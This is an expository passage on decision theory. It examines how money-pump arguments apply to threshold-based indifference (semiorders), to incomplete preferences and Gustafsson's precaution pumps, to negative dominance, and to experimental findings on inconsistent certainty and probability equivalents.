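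Someone who judges preferences by how well they serve people in real life can reject this assumption. The person with the trip might never lose anything by holding two equivalences, and might even avoid having to think harder about what they want. Gustafsson doesn't claim that consistent preferences are more useful. He also isn't troubled that, in experiments, people don't let traders pump them indefinitely. If they change their preferences to stop the losses, he thinks they have learned the lesson.

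His assumption requires the situation to be possible, and for some preferences it may not be. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountaineering trip would be cowardly. No trader can offer him the same option of staying at home in both comparisons, since staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering.

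The person with the trip might try a similar defence. Perhaps they would be prouder of having turned down a 60% ticket for the trip than of having turned down a 50% ticket. The trip with more pride could then be exactly as good as the 60% ticket, and the trip with less pride exactly as good as the 50% ticket. But if the pride is a good enough reason to prefer one trip to the other, the two trips are different options, and each has only one indifference probability.

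## Indifference that small improvements do not break

People can also judge the trip equal to two different tickets because they can't tell close options apart. Someone might find the trip about as good as a 60% chance of $1,000 and about as good as a 50% chance, yet clearly prefer the 60% chance when comparing the tickets directly. This is a more natural way to arrive at two probabilities than judging the trip exactly equal to both tickets, and it is much harder for a trader to exploit.

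### Too close to tell apart

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) built a theory of preference for people like this. His example is someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, increasing the sugar by a hundredth of a cube at a time from one cube to five. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers the first to the last. If indifference were transitive, they would have to be indifferent between the first and the last too.

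Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, compares this to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing all of them does. He names an economist called Armstrong, writing in 1939, as one of the first to argue that indifference is not always transitive. (This is not the Armstrong who wrote *Money pumping*.)

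In the simplest version of the theory, the person prefers X to Y only if the value of X exceeds the value of Y by more than some threshold d:

u(X) > u(Y) + d.

Two options tie if their values differ by at most d. Suppose the trip is worth 0.55, each ticket is worth its chance of winning, and d is 0.07. The trip then ties with every ticket from 48% to 62%, including the 50% and 60% tickets, which each differ from it by 0.05. But the 60% ticket is worth 0.10 more than the 50% ticket, so the person prefers the 60% ticket.

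Luce called preferences with this structure a semiorder. The logician Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, one of the three inventors of Mr. S., later defined a semiorder by three conditions:

1. The person doesn't prefer any option to itself.
2. If they prefer W to X and Y to Z, then they prefer W to Z or Y to X.
3. If they prefer W to X and X to Y, then any other option Z is worse than W or better than Y.

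The third condition is that if W beats X and X beats Y, no Z can tie with both W and Y. This holds in the threshold model because W is more than two thresholds above Y, so no Z can be within one threshold of both. Scott and Suppes proved that preferences over finitely many options meet the three conditions exactly when the formula above yields all the preferences for some assignment of values to the options and a single threshold. Luce also allowed the threshold to vary with the level of utility.

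### The small-improvement test

Improving one option slightly distinguishes these ties from exact equality. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it the preferred option, so someone who thought the trip exactly equal to the 60% ticket should prefer the trip once $5 is added to it. The person with the threshold still has no preference. If they value money in proportion to its amount, so that 0.01 on the scale is worth $10, the trip with $5 is worth 0.555 and still ties with a ticket worth 0.60.

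Philosophers usually apply the test to harder choices. In 1974, Ronald de Sousa imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but not to her virtue. In Ruth Chang's version, the choice is between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. If neither career is better, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to make the legal career better.

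De Sousa and Chang concluded that the options weren't equal. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that this conclusion also requires the premise that anything better than one of two equal options is better than the other. Transitivity implies this premise, which someone with a threshold denies. One can just as well start by assuming that the person can rank any two options. Since they prefer neither career, the careers must be equal, and since the raise doesn't break the tie, their preferences aren't transitive.

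Messerli and Reuter tried to make the argument without assuming transitivity. They assumed that the two options were equal, replaced one with the other in a comparison with the improved option, and derived a contradiction. But Raleigh replies that "equal" means equally good, not identical. Assuming that one can swap equally good options in every comparison means assuming the disputed part of transitivity again.

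A failed test therefore shows that a tie isn't exact equality, but it doesn't show why. The person may have a threshold, or may be unable to rank the options. Donald Regan suggested instead that a fully rational person would only be uncertain which option is better. Such a person could have a single indifference probability for the trip and not know whether it is closer to 50% or 60%.

### What it costs to force the swaps

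In the version of the three trades that adds a cent to each of the first two, the cent only has to break a tie. If the person strictly prefers an option only when its advantage exceeds a threshold, the sweetener has to be much larger. The table gives the condition under which the person strictly prefers each trade. The sweeteners s₁ and s₂ and the fee f are on the same scale as the values. Any money from earlier trades cancels because the person has it whether or not they accept the next trade.

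| Trade | The person prefers it if | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| the 60% ticket for the trip plus s₁ | 0.55 + s₁ > 0.60 + 0.07 | the trader adds more than $120 |
| the trip for the 50% ticket plus s₂ | 0.50 + s₂ > 0.55 + 0.07 | the trader adds more than $120 |
| the 50% ticket and f for the 60% ticket | 0.60 − f > 0.50 + 0.07 | the person pays less than $30 |

The trader pays out more than $240 and gets back less than $30, for a loss of more than $210 a round.

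This loss is three times the threshold wherever the trip stands on the scale. Each trade has to improve the person's position by more than d, so three trades have to improve it by more than 3d. The person ends the round with the ticket they started with, so the whole improvement has to come from the trader's cash. A loop of n trades costs the trader more than n × d, so adding trades increases the loss.

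The calculation works because the person has one consistent scale of value and merely overlooks small differences on it. Someone who judges the option exactly equal to both lotteries, and prefers the 60% ticket, has no such scale, so a cent, or the tiny trinket Armstrong suggests in *Money pumping*, is enough to make them trade.

The threshold also blocks the repair that attaches a $5 fee to the trip and a $20 fee to the 60% ticket. That repair works only if the person prefers the 50% ticket to the trip with its fee, but the trip with its fee is worth 0.545, so the person is indifferent between the two. Rotating the prizes with a fair die doesn't produce a cycle either, since each of the three gambles has an average value of 0.55. The person does have to reject the dominance principle behind the die repair, because they regard the first gamble's advantage over the second as too small to count.

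### Trading at mere indifference

The trader can still profit from someone who accepts any trade that isn't noticeably for the worse. This person will pay up to $20 to exchange the 60% ticket for the trip, because the trip minus $20 is worth 0.53, which is no more than 0.07 below 0.60. They will pay up to another $20 to exchange the trip for the 50% ticket. They will then pay up to $170 to get the 60% ticket back, since 0.60 − 0.17 is 0.43, which is 0.07 below the 50% ticket's 0.50. The trader can therefore collect up to $210 a round, or 3d.

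So with the same values and the same threshold, a person either gains more than $210 or loses up to $210, depending on what they do when options tie. The simplest protection is to keep what they have unless they prefer the trader's offer. But they would then turn down a free exchange of their 50% ticket for a 56% ticket, which is worth $60 more on average.

Breaking ties by some other consideration can be worse. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar and who, when two cups taste the same, takes the one with less sugar. So they prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and they prefer three because they like sweet coffee. The tie-breaker has turned a harmless pair of ties into a cycle of strict preferences, which a trader can exploit.

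### Walking down to nothing

Someone who is willing to trade whenever they are indifferent can lose much more, even without the trip. The trader offers a 59% ticket for the 60% ticket, then a 58% ticket for that, and so on, and the person is indifferent at every step. After sixty swaps they have a ticket with no chance of winning, which they consider far worse than the one they started with. Steps can be as large as seven percentage points, so nine swaps are enough. The person would then pay almost $530 to recover the 60% ticket.

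The trader can't force this series of trades either. Each one-percentage-point drop lowers the ticket's value by $10, but the person prefers the trade only if paid more than $80 to make it. Sixty such trades would cost the trader more than $4,800 to take away a ticket worth $600.

Someone who foresees the whole series of offers could adopt a rule never to accept a ticket noticeably worse than the one they began with. They would trade down to the 53% ticket, which still ties with the 60% ticket, and refuse the 52% ticket. The same rule would make them refuse to trade the trip for the 50% ticket. But they would still have lost seven percentage points for nothing. They would also have to remember where they started, because the 53% and 52% tickets tie when they consider only those two. Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open matter to a choice rules out using the starting ticket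 in this way.

### A fact about perception or a standard of rationality

The threshold has a lot in its favour as a description of people. The nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner studied the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person notices, and Luce wanted a counterpart for preference. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the usual economic assumptions imply "virtually perfect discriminating power", which nobody has. Suzuki treats thresholds as a form of bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for how people decide with limited time, information and ability to calculate. According to Raleigh, a study by Messerli and Reuter suggests that a significant majority of people violate transitivity when they face hard choices like Chang's.

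On the person's own scale, the 60% ticket is better than the trip, and sixty unnoticed losses add up to the whole value of the ticket. Someone who can't feel each loss therefore has a good reason to look for another way to detect it instead of ignoring it.

Gustafsson points out that people can tell similar cups of coffee apart indirectly. If a cup with one lump of sugar tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two lumps doesn't, then the cups with one and two lumps must differ. The same method works for the trip. The person prefers the 60% ticket to the 50% ticket but doesn't prefer the trip to the 50% ticket, which suggests that the 60% ticket is better than the trip. They also prefer the 60% ticket to the 50% ticket but not to the trip, which suggests that the trip is better than the 50% ticket.

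With enough comparisons, the person can find a single probability at which a ticket matches the trip. Every ticket above 62% beats the trip, and the trip beats every ticket below 48%. Only the 55% ticket has the same two limits. This fits Broome's proposed definition, by which two options are equally good only if neither is better, everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. A 65% ticket beats the trip but ties with the 60% ticket, so by this definition the trip and the 60% ticket aren't equally good, although the person is indifferent between them when comparing only those two.

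A defender of thresholds can say that some differences don't matter, no matter how well people can detect them. Lehmann adds a lottery for a trip to Paris to his example of the Hawaii lottery and the free magazine. After long thought, the person decides that the two holidays are equally good. To Lehmann, it seems unreasonable that adding the magazine to the Hawaii lottery should overturn such careful deliberation. But the length of the deliberation is a weak reason for ignoring the magazine. If the deliberation established that the holidays were exactly equal, the magazine should break the tie between the lotteries. If it doesn't, the person probably reached only a rough answer.

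### Ties that survive a small cost

The comparison with coffee is also limited, because people can't taste a hundredth of a sugar cube but can read the number on a ticket. A person who applied a 0.07 threshold to everything wouldn't prefer a 60% ticket to a 55% ticket, or a ticket plus $50 to the ticket alone, and hardly anyone is like that. A more realistic person compares two tickets or two sums of money exactly, and is vague only about how tickets or money compare with a weekend away.

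Sweeteners don't work much better on this person. The trader still has to add more than $120 to each of the first two swaps. The person will now pay almost $100 to exchange the 50% ticket for the 60% ticket, because they notice the whole difference, but the trader loses more than $140 (2d) a round.

They are more vulnerable in another way. They prefer the 60% ticket to the same ticket with a $5 fee, and prefer that to the ticket with a $10 fee, yet they judge the trip equal to all three. This violates Scott and Suppes's third condition, so their preferences aren't a semiorder. Gustafsson's reply about the trips to Austin and Boston applies to them. The pump he has in mind is a variant of his Precaution Money Pump, which targets people who can't rank two options at all (a preferential gap).

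That pump requires this pattern, in which an option ties with something else whether it has no fee, a fee or a larger fee, although each increase makes the option noticeably worse. Someone with a uniform threshold can't have the pattern. They notice a fee increase only if it exceeds $70, so the ticket with the larger fee would be more than $140 worse than the ticket with no fee, and nothing can be within $70 of both. Gustafsson's reply therefore works against someone who reads the numbers on the tickets and is vague only about the trip, but not against someone who overlooks small differences everywhere.

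## When the person cannot rank the option against a range of lotteries

Someone who gives both 50% and 60% as the chance that matches the trip may only be naming numbers they can't rule out, because an analyst pressed them for an answer. They may know that they prefer the trip to a 40% chance of $1,000, and prefer a 70% chance to the trip, but have no settled opinion about the chances in between. In that case, both equivalences the trader relied on are false, and the contradiction disappears.

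### Neither better, worse nor equal

A person has a preferential gap between two options if they consider neither at least as good as the other. Someone who is indifferent considers each at least as good as the other. In both cases the person has no preference, and Gustafsson points out that this difference alone wouldn't matter in practice, because relabeling every indifference in a consistent set of preferences as a gap would make them no easier to exploit. He therefore also requires a gap to survive some small changes that make an option worse, such as a $5 fee, which would break an exact tie.

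In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann described a case much like the trip. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of chances of coffee over which the person can't rank the cocoa and the lottery, rather than an exact chance at which the preference switches.

This person violates completeness, because they can't rank every pair of options. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought that completeness, like the other axioms, describes people inaccurately, but that it is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

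One reason to find completeness too demanding is that nobody has opinions about every pair of possible lotteries. Gustafsson replies that nobody needs to. A calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers you enter without having every sum stored. Similarly, completeness requires only that people be able to rank any two options when they compare them. This answers the worry about limited minds, but it doesn't help the person with the trip, who has compared it with a 55% ticket and still can't rank the two.

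*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) finds random error inadequate as a defence of completeness. According to this defence, the person does have a single indifference probability but reports it with some random error, naming 50% on one day and 60% on another. But people's stated preferences also change systematically when the same options are presented differently, which random error wouldn't produce.

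The person might also say that they do rank the trip against every ticket, but that it is indeterminate where the ranking changes, just as it may be indeterminate how many hairs a bald man can have. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational people may have gaps in their preferences, but works if their preferences must be complete and may only be indeterminate. His later book therefore argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for transitivity.

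### A range of utilities

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because it gives every option a number and any two numbers can be ranked. Many economists use a set of utility functions instead. The person considers X at least as good as Y if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. If some functions give X a higher expected utility and others give Y a higher one, the person can't rank the two.

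Suppose every function gives $1,000 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, but the functions give the trip every utility from 0.45 to 0.65. Three of them are enough to show how the rule works:

| Chance of $1,000 | Trip at 0.45 | Trip at 0.55 | Trip at 0.65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | trip | trip | trip | prefers the trip |
| 50% | ticket | trip | trip | gap |
| 60% | ticket | ticket | trip | gap |
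| 70% | ticket | ticket | ticket | prefers the ticket |

The trip has a lower bound of 45% and an upper bound of 65% here, rather than an indifference probability, because no ticket has the same utility as the trip according to every function. The person prefers the trip to any ticket at 45% or below, prefers any ticket at 65% or above to the trip, and can't rank the trip against the tickets in between. At exactly 45%, one function assigns the two equal utility and all the others assign the trip more, which is enough for a preference.

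All the functions agree that a 60% ticket is better than a 50% ticket, so the person still satisfies monotonicity. The person also satisfies transitivity, because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. Being unable to rank the trip against either ticket doesn't imply anything about how the tickets compare with each other.

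A lottery can have a range of sure sums instead of a single certainty equivalent. Suppose someone with $1,000 in savings can't decide how cautious to be and has two utility functions, one proportional to money and the other the logarithm of their total wealth. A 50% ticket is worth $500 under the first and about $414 under the second. The person prefers the ticket to $400 and prefers $550 to the ticket, but can't rank the ticket against $450. Unlike the dealer who bids $400 and asks $450, this person has no single value in mind for the ticket.

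People can also be unsure about the odds, as with a bet on a horse. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau represents such a person by a set of pairs, each made up of a utility function and an assignment of probabilities. The bounds for the bet are then the lowest and highest expected utilities over the pairs. Nau shows that if we drop completeness from the usual axioms, we get a convenient representation of this kind only if we also strengthen the axiom that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which event delivers it.

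The two bounds leave out some of the information in the set of utility functions. If $5 adds 0.005 to the trip's utility under every function, then every function ranks the trip with $5 above the trip alone, so the person prefers it. The ranges alone don't reveal this preference, because the range for the trip with $5, from 0.455 to 0.655, overlaps almost completely with the range for the trip alone.

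*Small Amendment Arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) also questions whether gaps cause any trouble for choice. It examines three similar tests, including the small-improvement test from the last section. It concludes that they need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and arguably show one only if the person can rank all the options after all. This fits the example, since someone with gaps can choose between the trip and the 60% ticket without going against any preference.

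### Swaps that the person may make but need not

The trader could try the original two swaps on the person whose preferences have gaps, offering the trip for the 60% ticket and then the 50% ticket for the trip. Neither swap goes against the person's preferences, so they may make both, lose ten percentage points of their chance of winning and get nothing in return. But they have no reason to make either swap, even if the trader adds a cent.

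To guarantee the first swap, the trader would have to add $150 to the trip, which raises its lowest utility to 0.60. The second swap also costs the trader $150, because the 50% ticket has to match the trip's highest utility of 0.65. The person will then pay almost $100 to exchange the 50% ticket for the 60% ticket, so the trader loses more than $200 a round. No other prices would let the trader profit. If the person prefers every trade, then each trade raises their utility or leaves it unchanged under every one of their utility functions, so they can't have less money than they started with when they get their original ticket back.

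Foresight changes what the trader can do. Gustafsson begins with what he calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. The person owns the 60% ticket and knows that the trader will make two offers:

1. Exchange the 60% ticket for the trip.
2. If they accept, exchange the trip for the 60% ticket with a $5 fee.

At the second offer, the person can't rank the trip against the ticket with its $5 fee, so neither choice is irrational. If they accept both offers, they have paid $5 for a ticket they could have kept for free. But they may also refuse the second offer and keep the trip, in which case the trader has only exchanged the trip for the ticket. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone.

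He then asks where the person who accepts both offers goes wrong. His answer has four steps:

1. Accepting both offers is irrational, because the person knowingly ends up paying for what they could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The second choice isn't irrational. By then only the trip and the ticket with its fee are available, and the person prefers neither.
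4. So the first choice is irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later, so it is irrational even if they go on to keep the trip.

The person should therefore refuse the first swap as a precaution. More generally, Gustafsson says it is irrational to choose an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative would and can't lead to anything better. An option "might lead" to an outcome if the person could reach it through later choices that aren't irrational.

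Rabinowicz has questioned the second step using a set of rankings. Suppose the person is undecided between valuing the trip at 0.63 and at 0.50. The first swap looks good at 0.63, since the 60% ticket is worth only 0.60. The second looks good at 0.50, since the ticket with its fee is worth 0.595. Each swap is therefore an improvement on one of the rankings, but on both rankings keeping the ticket is better than making both swaps. The series is irrational even though neither choice is. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the series is useless unless it requires a different choice at some point. A defender of Rabinowicz could answer that it does so at the second offer, by requiring the person to take the first into account. But this contradicts Gustafsson's third step.

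A precaution isn't always available. In what Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the person first has to choose between the ticket and the trip. The trader then offers them the other one for $5. Whichever they choose first, they may then pay for something they could have taken for free. The trader still can't be sure of making money, because the person may refuse the second offer.

### Paying as a precaution

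Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump turns the person's caution against them. The person owns the 60% ticket, and the trader will make up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the dealings:

1. Keep the ticket for a $5 fee.
2. Keep the ticket for a $10 fee.
3. Exchange the ticket for the trip.
4. Exchange the ticket for the trip with a $5 booking fee.

Someone who refuses all four keeps the ticket and pays nothing. Working backward from the last offer gives the following results:

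| Offer | If the person accepts | What refusing might lead to | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the trip, $5 poorer | the ticket | either |
| 3 | the trip | the ticket, or the trip and $5 poorer | accept |
| 2 | the ticket, $10 poorer | the trip | either |
| 1 | the ticket, $5 poorer | the trip, or the ticket and $10 poorer | accept |

At the third offer, refusing might leave the person with the trip and its fee, which is worse than the trip alone. It can't lead to anything they prefer to the trip, because they don't prefer the ticket. So they would accept the third offer as a precaution. This means they would no longer end up with the free ticket if they refused the first offer. Refusing it might lead to a $10 fee and can't lead to anything they prefer to paying $5, so they pay the $5.

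Using the same kind of reasoning as in his pump against cyclic preferences, Gustafsson also shows that the argument doesn't require people to trust themselves after an irrational choice. If the gaps remain with slightly larger fees too, the trader can add earlier offers and collect a large sum.

The argument needs these assumptions:

- People predict their later choices by backward induction, at least at offers they can reach without having chosen irrationally.
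- It is irrational to pay for something one knows one could have kept for free.
- Gaps survive some small fees, and if a gap survives a fee on one of the two options, it also survives some fee on the other.
- Only the options still open matter to a choice.
- An irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the person's beliefs or preferences were already irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact choose later.
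- The trader could possibly make these offers, and preferences are irrational if they would force someone to choose irrationally in a possible situation.

Gustafsson defends the assumption about fees on both options by saying that whatever makes the comparison difficult should affect both equally. The person with the trip satisfies this assumption, because a fee below $150 on the 60% ticket leaves the gap in place, and so does a booking fee below $50 on the trip.

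The rule of precaution is harder to accept. The person could refuse the third offer and then keep the ticket when the trader makes the fourth. Nobody can make them pay the booking fee. Avoiding a danger makes sense when one can't control it, but the danger here is a choice that the person would make freely and has no particular wish to make.

Gustafsson considers someone who is certain that they will break such ties in a particular way, such as by always keeping what they have. He admits that it seems puzzling to require a precaution from this person, but he thinks his argument for precaution still applies, because it doesn't involve what people believe about their later choices. That reply depends on the assumption that only open options matter. If someone is allowed to follow a rule at the fourth offer because it has kept them out of trouble, they don't need the precaution, and the trader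 doesn't get the $5.

### Remembering what one gave up

The person can protect themselves by never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose they exchange the 60% ticket for the trip. They will then refuse the 50% ticket because it is worse than the ticket they gave up, even though they have no preference between it and the trip. They will also refuse to buy back the 60% ticket for $5, which defeats the Single-Souring Money Pump.

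The same policy defeats the Precaution Money Pump. Someone who has refused to pay $5 won't pay $10. If they also refuse the trip at the third offer, they won't accept the trip with a booking fee at the fourth. So refusing the first offer leads to either the trip or a free ticket. The trip is no worse than paying $5 for the ticket, and the free ticket is better, so even Gustafsson's rule of precaution now recommends refusing the first offer.

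The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends this policy in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), which discusses artificial agents. People who study such agents use money pumps to predict how advanced systems will behave, as well as to say what rationality requires. Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions, and he thinks one crucial assumption is likely to be false.

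Following the policy gradually makes a person's choices look more complete. Suppose they turn down a 64% ticket in favour of the trip. From then on, they will keep the trip rather than take any ticket below 64%, as though the trip were better. An observer who saw only these later choices might conclude that the trip has an indifference probability between 64% and 65%. Now suppose a second person, who differs only in the offers they have received, earlier turned down the trip plus $20 in favour of a 50% ticket. They would refuse to exchange that ticket for the trip alone, and an observer might conclude that they value the trip at less than 50%.

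Gustafsson objects to this kind of dependence on the past. Two people with the same preferences might each have the trip, one because she gave up a 60% ticket for it and the other because she got it as a present. If a trader offers each of them a 50% ticket in exchange for the trip, they face the same choice with the same possible results, but the policy forbids only the first to accept. As with resolute plans, Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs.

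The comparison with sunk costs is imperfect, however. People who honor sunk costs usually choose something they like less because of what they have already spent. The person with the trip uses the past only to decide between two acceptable options when their preferences leave the choice open. That is easier to defend than the resolute choice of someone with cyclic preferences, who has to refuse an offer they strictly prefer. Gustafsson could still say that the policy gives the person no reason to regard the 50% ticket as the wrong choice at that moment. But the person needs only a reason to adopt a harmless habit, and avoiding losses is such a reason.

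The policy needs an exception when every remaining option is worse than something the person gave up. If the travel agent cancels the trip and offers a 50% ticket as compensation, refusing it would leave the person with nothing.

The economist Michael Mandler offered a broader defence of gaps in 2005. On his view, people are rational if their choices don't lead them to outcomes that are worse by their own preferences, and they can meet this standard without ranking every option. A person who keeps what they have unless they prefer the trader's offer will meet it in all the pumps above. They refuse to swap the 60% ticket for the trip, and if they know they would also refuse the trip with its fee, they don't need to pay anyone to leave. This rule requires less memory than Thornley's, but it makes people turn down acceptable swaps. Someone who owned the trip and considered each offer separately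 would refuse a 60% ticket even if the trader would later exchange it for the trip plus $50.

Ruth Chang, whose example of the two careers appeared in the last section, questions whether such people have failed to compare their options. She holds that the careers are on a par, a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. If the trip and the 60% ticket are on a par, someone who declines to rank them may not have overlooked anything. Telling them to think harder until they find a single indifference probability would then be a mistake. Parity doesn't by itself protect anyone from a trader, though, so a person who accepts Chang's view still needs a policy for the second swap.

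### Certainty equivalents alongside gaps

Gaps also raise a problem even without traders, and assuming that lotteries have certainty equivalents makes it worse. Suppose the person values money in proportion to its amount, so that a 60% ticket is exactly as good as $600 and a 50% ticket exactly as good as $500. By transitivity, someone who can't rank the trip against the tickets can't rank it against $600 or $500 either, so the gap now lies between options they could have for certain.

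The person owns the trip and has some cash. A travel agent will toss a coin. On heads, the person sells their trip for $600, and on tails, they buy a second trip, just as good to them as the first, for $500. Should they want the toss if they prefer neither the sale nor the purchase to doing nothing?

According to every utility function in their set, they should accept the toss. If the trip is worth $450 to them, they gain $150 on heads and lose $50 on tails. If it is worth $650, they lose $50 on heads and gain $150 on tails. The average gain is $50 in both cases and for any value in between. So they prefer the toss to doing nothing, although they don't prefer either of its results to doing nothing.

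Lederman finds this hard to accept. In his example, a consumer would like one more apple and one more orange, but can't say whether gaining four apples and losing two oranges would be an improvement, or whether gaining four oranges and losing two apples would be. A coin toss between the two trades brings one extra apple and one extra orange on average. But the consumer will end up with the result of only one trade, and they prefer neither result to what they have.

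He proposes a principle called negative dominance, which says that a person should prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Anyone who can rank all the outcomes will satisfy it under any reasonable theory. If they don't prefer any outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second, then every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first, so the second lottery must be at least as good too.

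There is also an argument for the toss. If the person could sell one trip for $600 and buy another for $500, they would have a trip and $100 more than they started with, which is clearly better. Under each utility function, the coin toss counts as half of this deal. But the person gets only one side of the deal, and once the coin lands they can't say that they are better off.

Lederman shows that the conflict doesn't depend on assuming that every lottery is as good as its average. It is enough to assume this for lotteries in which only one kind of fruit varies, together with independence. Take a consumer who prefers one outcome to another only if it has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. The proof goes as follows, with numbers filled in:

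1. A coin toss between gaining and losing two apples is as good as no change, and so is the same toss with oranges. By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four results a chance of one in four is also as good as no change.
2. Add two oranges to the result in which the consumer loses two apples, and two apples to the result in which they lose two oranges. By independence, the lottery is now better than no change.
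3. In two of the four results, the consumer now gains two oranges, and either loses two apples or has the same number as before. Those two results together are as good as gaining two oranges and losing one apple. In the same way, the other two are as good as gaining two apples and losing one orange.
4. So a coin toss between these two exchanges is better than no change, although the consumer prefers neither exchange to no change. This violates negative dominance.

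The consumer needn't be neutral about risk. The conflict remains if each lottery over one kind of fruit has a certainty equivalent between its best and worst results, and if, for any three amounts of that fruit, some lottery between the most and the least is as good as the middle amount. It also remains if the consumer accepts some exchanges of apples for oranges, as long as there are enough other exchanges they can't rank.

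Lederman's second result doesn't use independence. It assumes that every lottery has a certainty equivalent, and that the number of apples in the equivalent depends only on the lottery's chances of yielding various numbers of apples, and likewise for oranges. Together with a mild condition on lotteries over a single fruit, these assumptions also conflict with negative dominance. Lederman doesn't regard this as strong evidence against negative dominance, because he sees little reason to assume that every lottery has a certainty equivalent when some outcomes can't be ranked.

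Replacing certainty equivalents with ranges doesn't by itself solve the problem. Lederman considers a consumer who can't rank a coin toss between gaining and losing four oranges against any change of less than one orange, but considers the toss better than losing one orange and worse than gaining one. If the consumer has such ranges for all such lotteries and satisfies independence, they still violate negative dominance. This proof depends more on the consumer's refusal to trade apples for oranges, and Lederman leaves open whether someone who accepts enough exchanges could avoid the conflict.

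Someone with gaps therefore has to reject or weaken some principle. The economists who represent people by sets of utilities keep independence, so they have to reject negative dominance in cases like the travel agent's coin. Lederman instead explores keeping negative dominance and weakening independence. In his theory, a lottery is as good as its average if the person can rank all its outcomes against one another, as with a ticket that pays $1,000 or nothing. The person can't rank all the outcomes of the toss between the two exchanges of fruit, so the toss need not have a certainty equivalent. He proves that these assumptions are consistent with each other and with a principle that implies monotonicity, so a person can weaken independence in this way and still prefer a 60% ticket to a 50% ticket. But he hasn't found a simple formula for such preferences, and he says that the failures of independence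 are of a new kind that caution about risk doesn't explain.

One can also take the conflict as a reason to reject gaps. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) applies negative dominance to what is good for people rather than to what they prefer. Suppose that neither of two lives, a and b, is better than the other, that they are not equally good, and that this remains true if a gets slightly better. In one lottery, two people both get a if a coin lands heads and both get b if it lands tails. In a second lottery, heads gives the first person the improved a and the second person b, while tails gives the first person b and the second person a. The second lottery offers the first person a better prospect and the second person an equally good one, so it seems better overall. But each of its results gives one person a or the improved a and the other person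 b, while each result of the first lottery gives both people the same kind of life. There is a strong argument that no result of the second lottery is better than any result of the first.

Tarsney and colleagues conclude that many kinds of gaps in value are impossible. A defender of gaps can instead reject negative dominance and say that the second lottery is better because it improves one person's prospects without worsening the other's. They would also tell the person with the trip to accept the travel agent's coin toss.

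## What people do when asked for equivalents

In experiments, people often give two different equivalents for the same option. Experimenters usually get the two answers by asking two different questions, so the conflict need not mean that anyone judges the option equal to both lotteries, as the money pump requires. It could also come from careless answers, the wording of the questions, or opinions too vague to put a number on.

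### A sum of money, then a probability

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) report four experiments in which they asked people for a certainty equivalent and later for a related indifference probability, or the other way round. Suppose someone says a 50% chance of $1,000 is exactly as good as $400. When later asked what chance of $1,000 is exactly as good as $400, they should answer 50%. If they say 60%, they have judged $400 exactly as good as two different tickets, as the person in the earlier sections did with the trip.

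This test doesn't assume expected utility theory. The person from earlier who squares probabilities would pass it. They judge the 50% ticket equal to $250, and when they look for the chance that matches $250, they need a probability whose square is 0.25, which is again 50%.

Hershey and Schoemaker found that people failed the test, mostly in the same direction. Questions about probabilities gave systematically higher utilities than questions about sums of money. In the example, the first answer gives $400 a utility of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.6. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, so the type of question seems to affect the answer.

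One possible reason is that people treat a sum named in the question as already theirs. The person described earlier gives losses twice the weight of gains, and finds $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000 equally good as gifts. Asked what chance of $1,000 would make them give up $500, they see a gain of $500 if they win and a loss of $500 if they don't. If p is the chance of winning, the two balance when p = 2 × (1 − p), so they say 67%.

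Two stated equivalents are weak evidence that a person would make the two swaps. To exploit both answers, a trader would have to buy the person's 67% ticket for $500 and then sell them a 50% ticket at the same price. But once the person owns the 67% ticket, selling it feels like risking a loss, and by the same rule they would want $800 for it, so they would refuse the first swap.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

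Experimenters have studied conflicts between prices and choices much more thoroughly. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with about the same average payout. Each pair had a safer bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a riskier one, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose between the two bets and later put a price on each separately.

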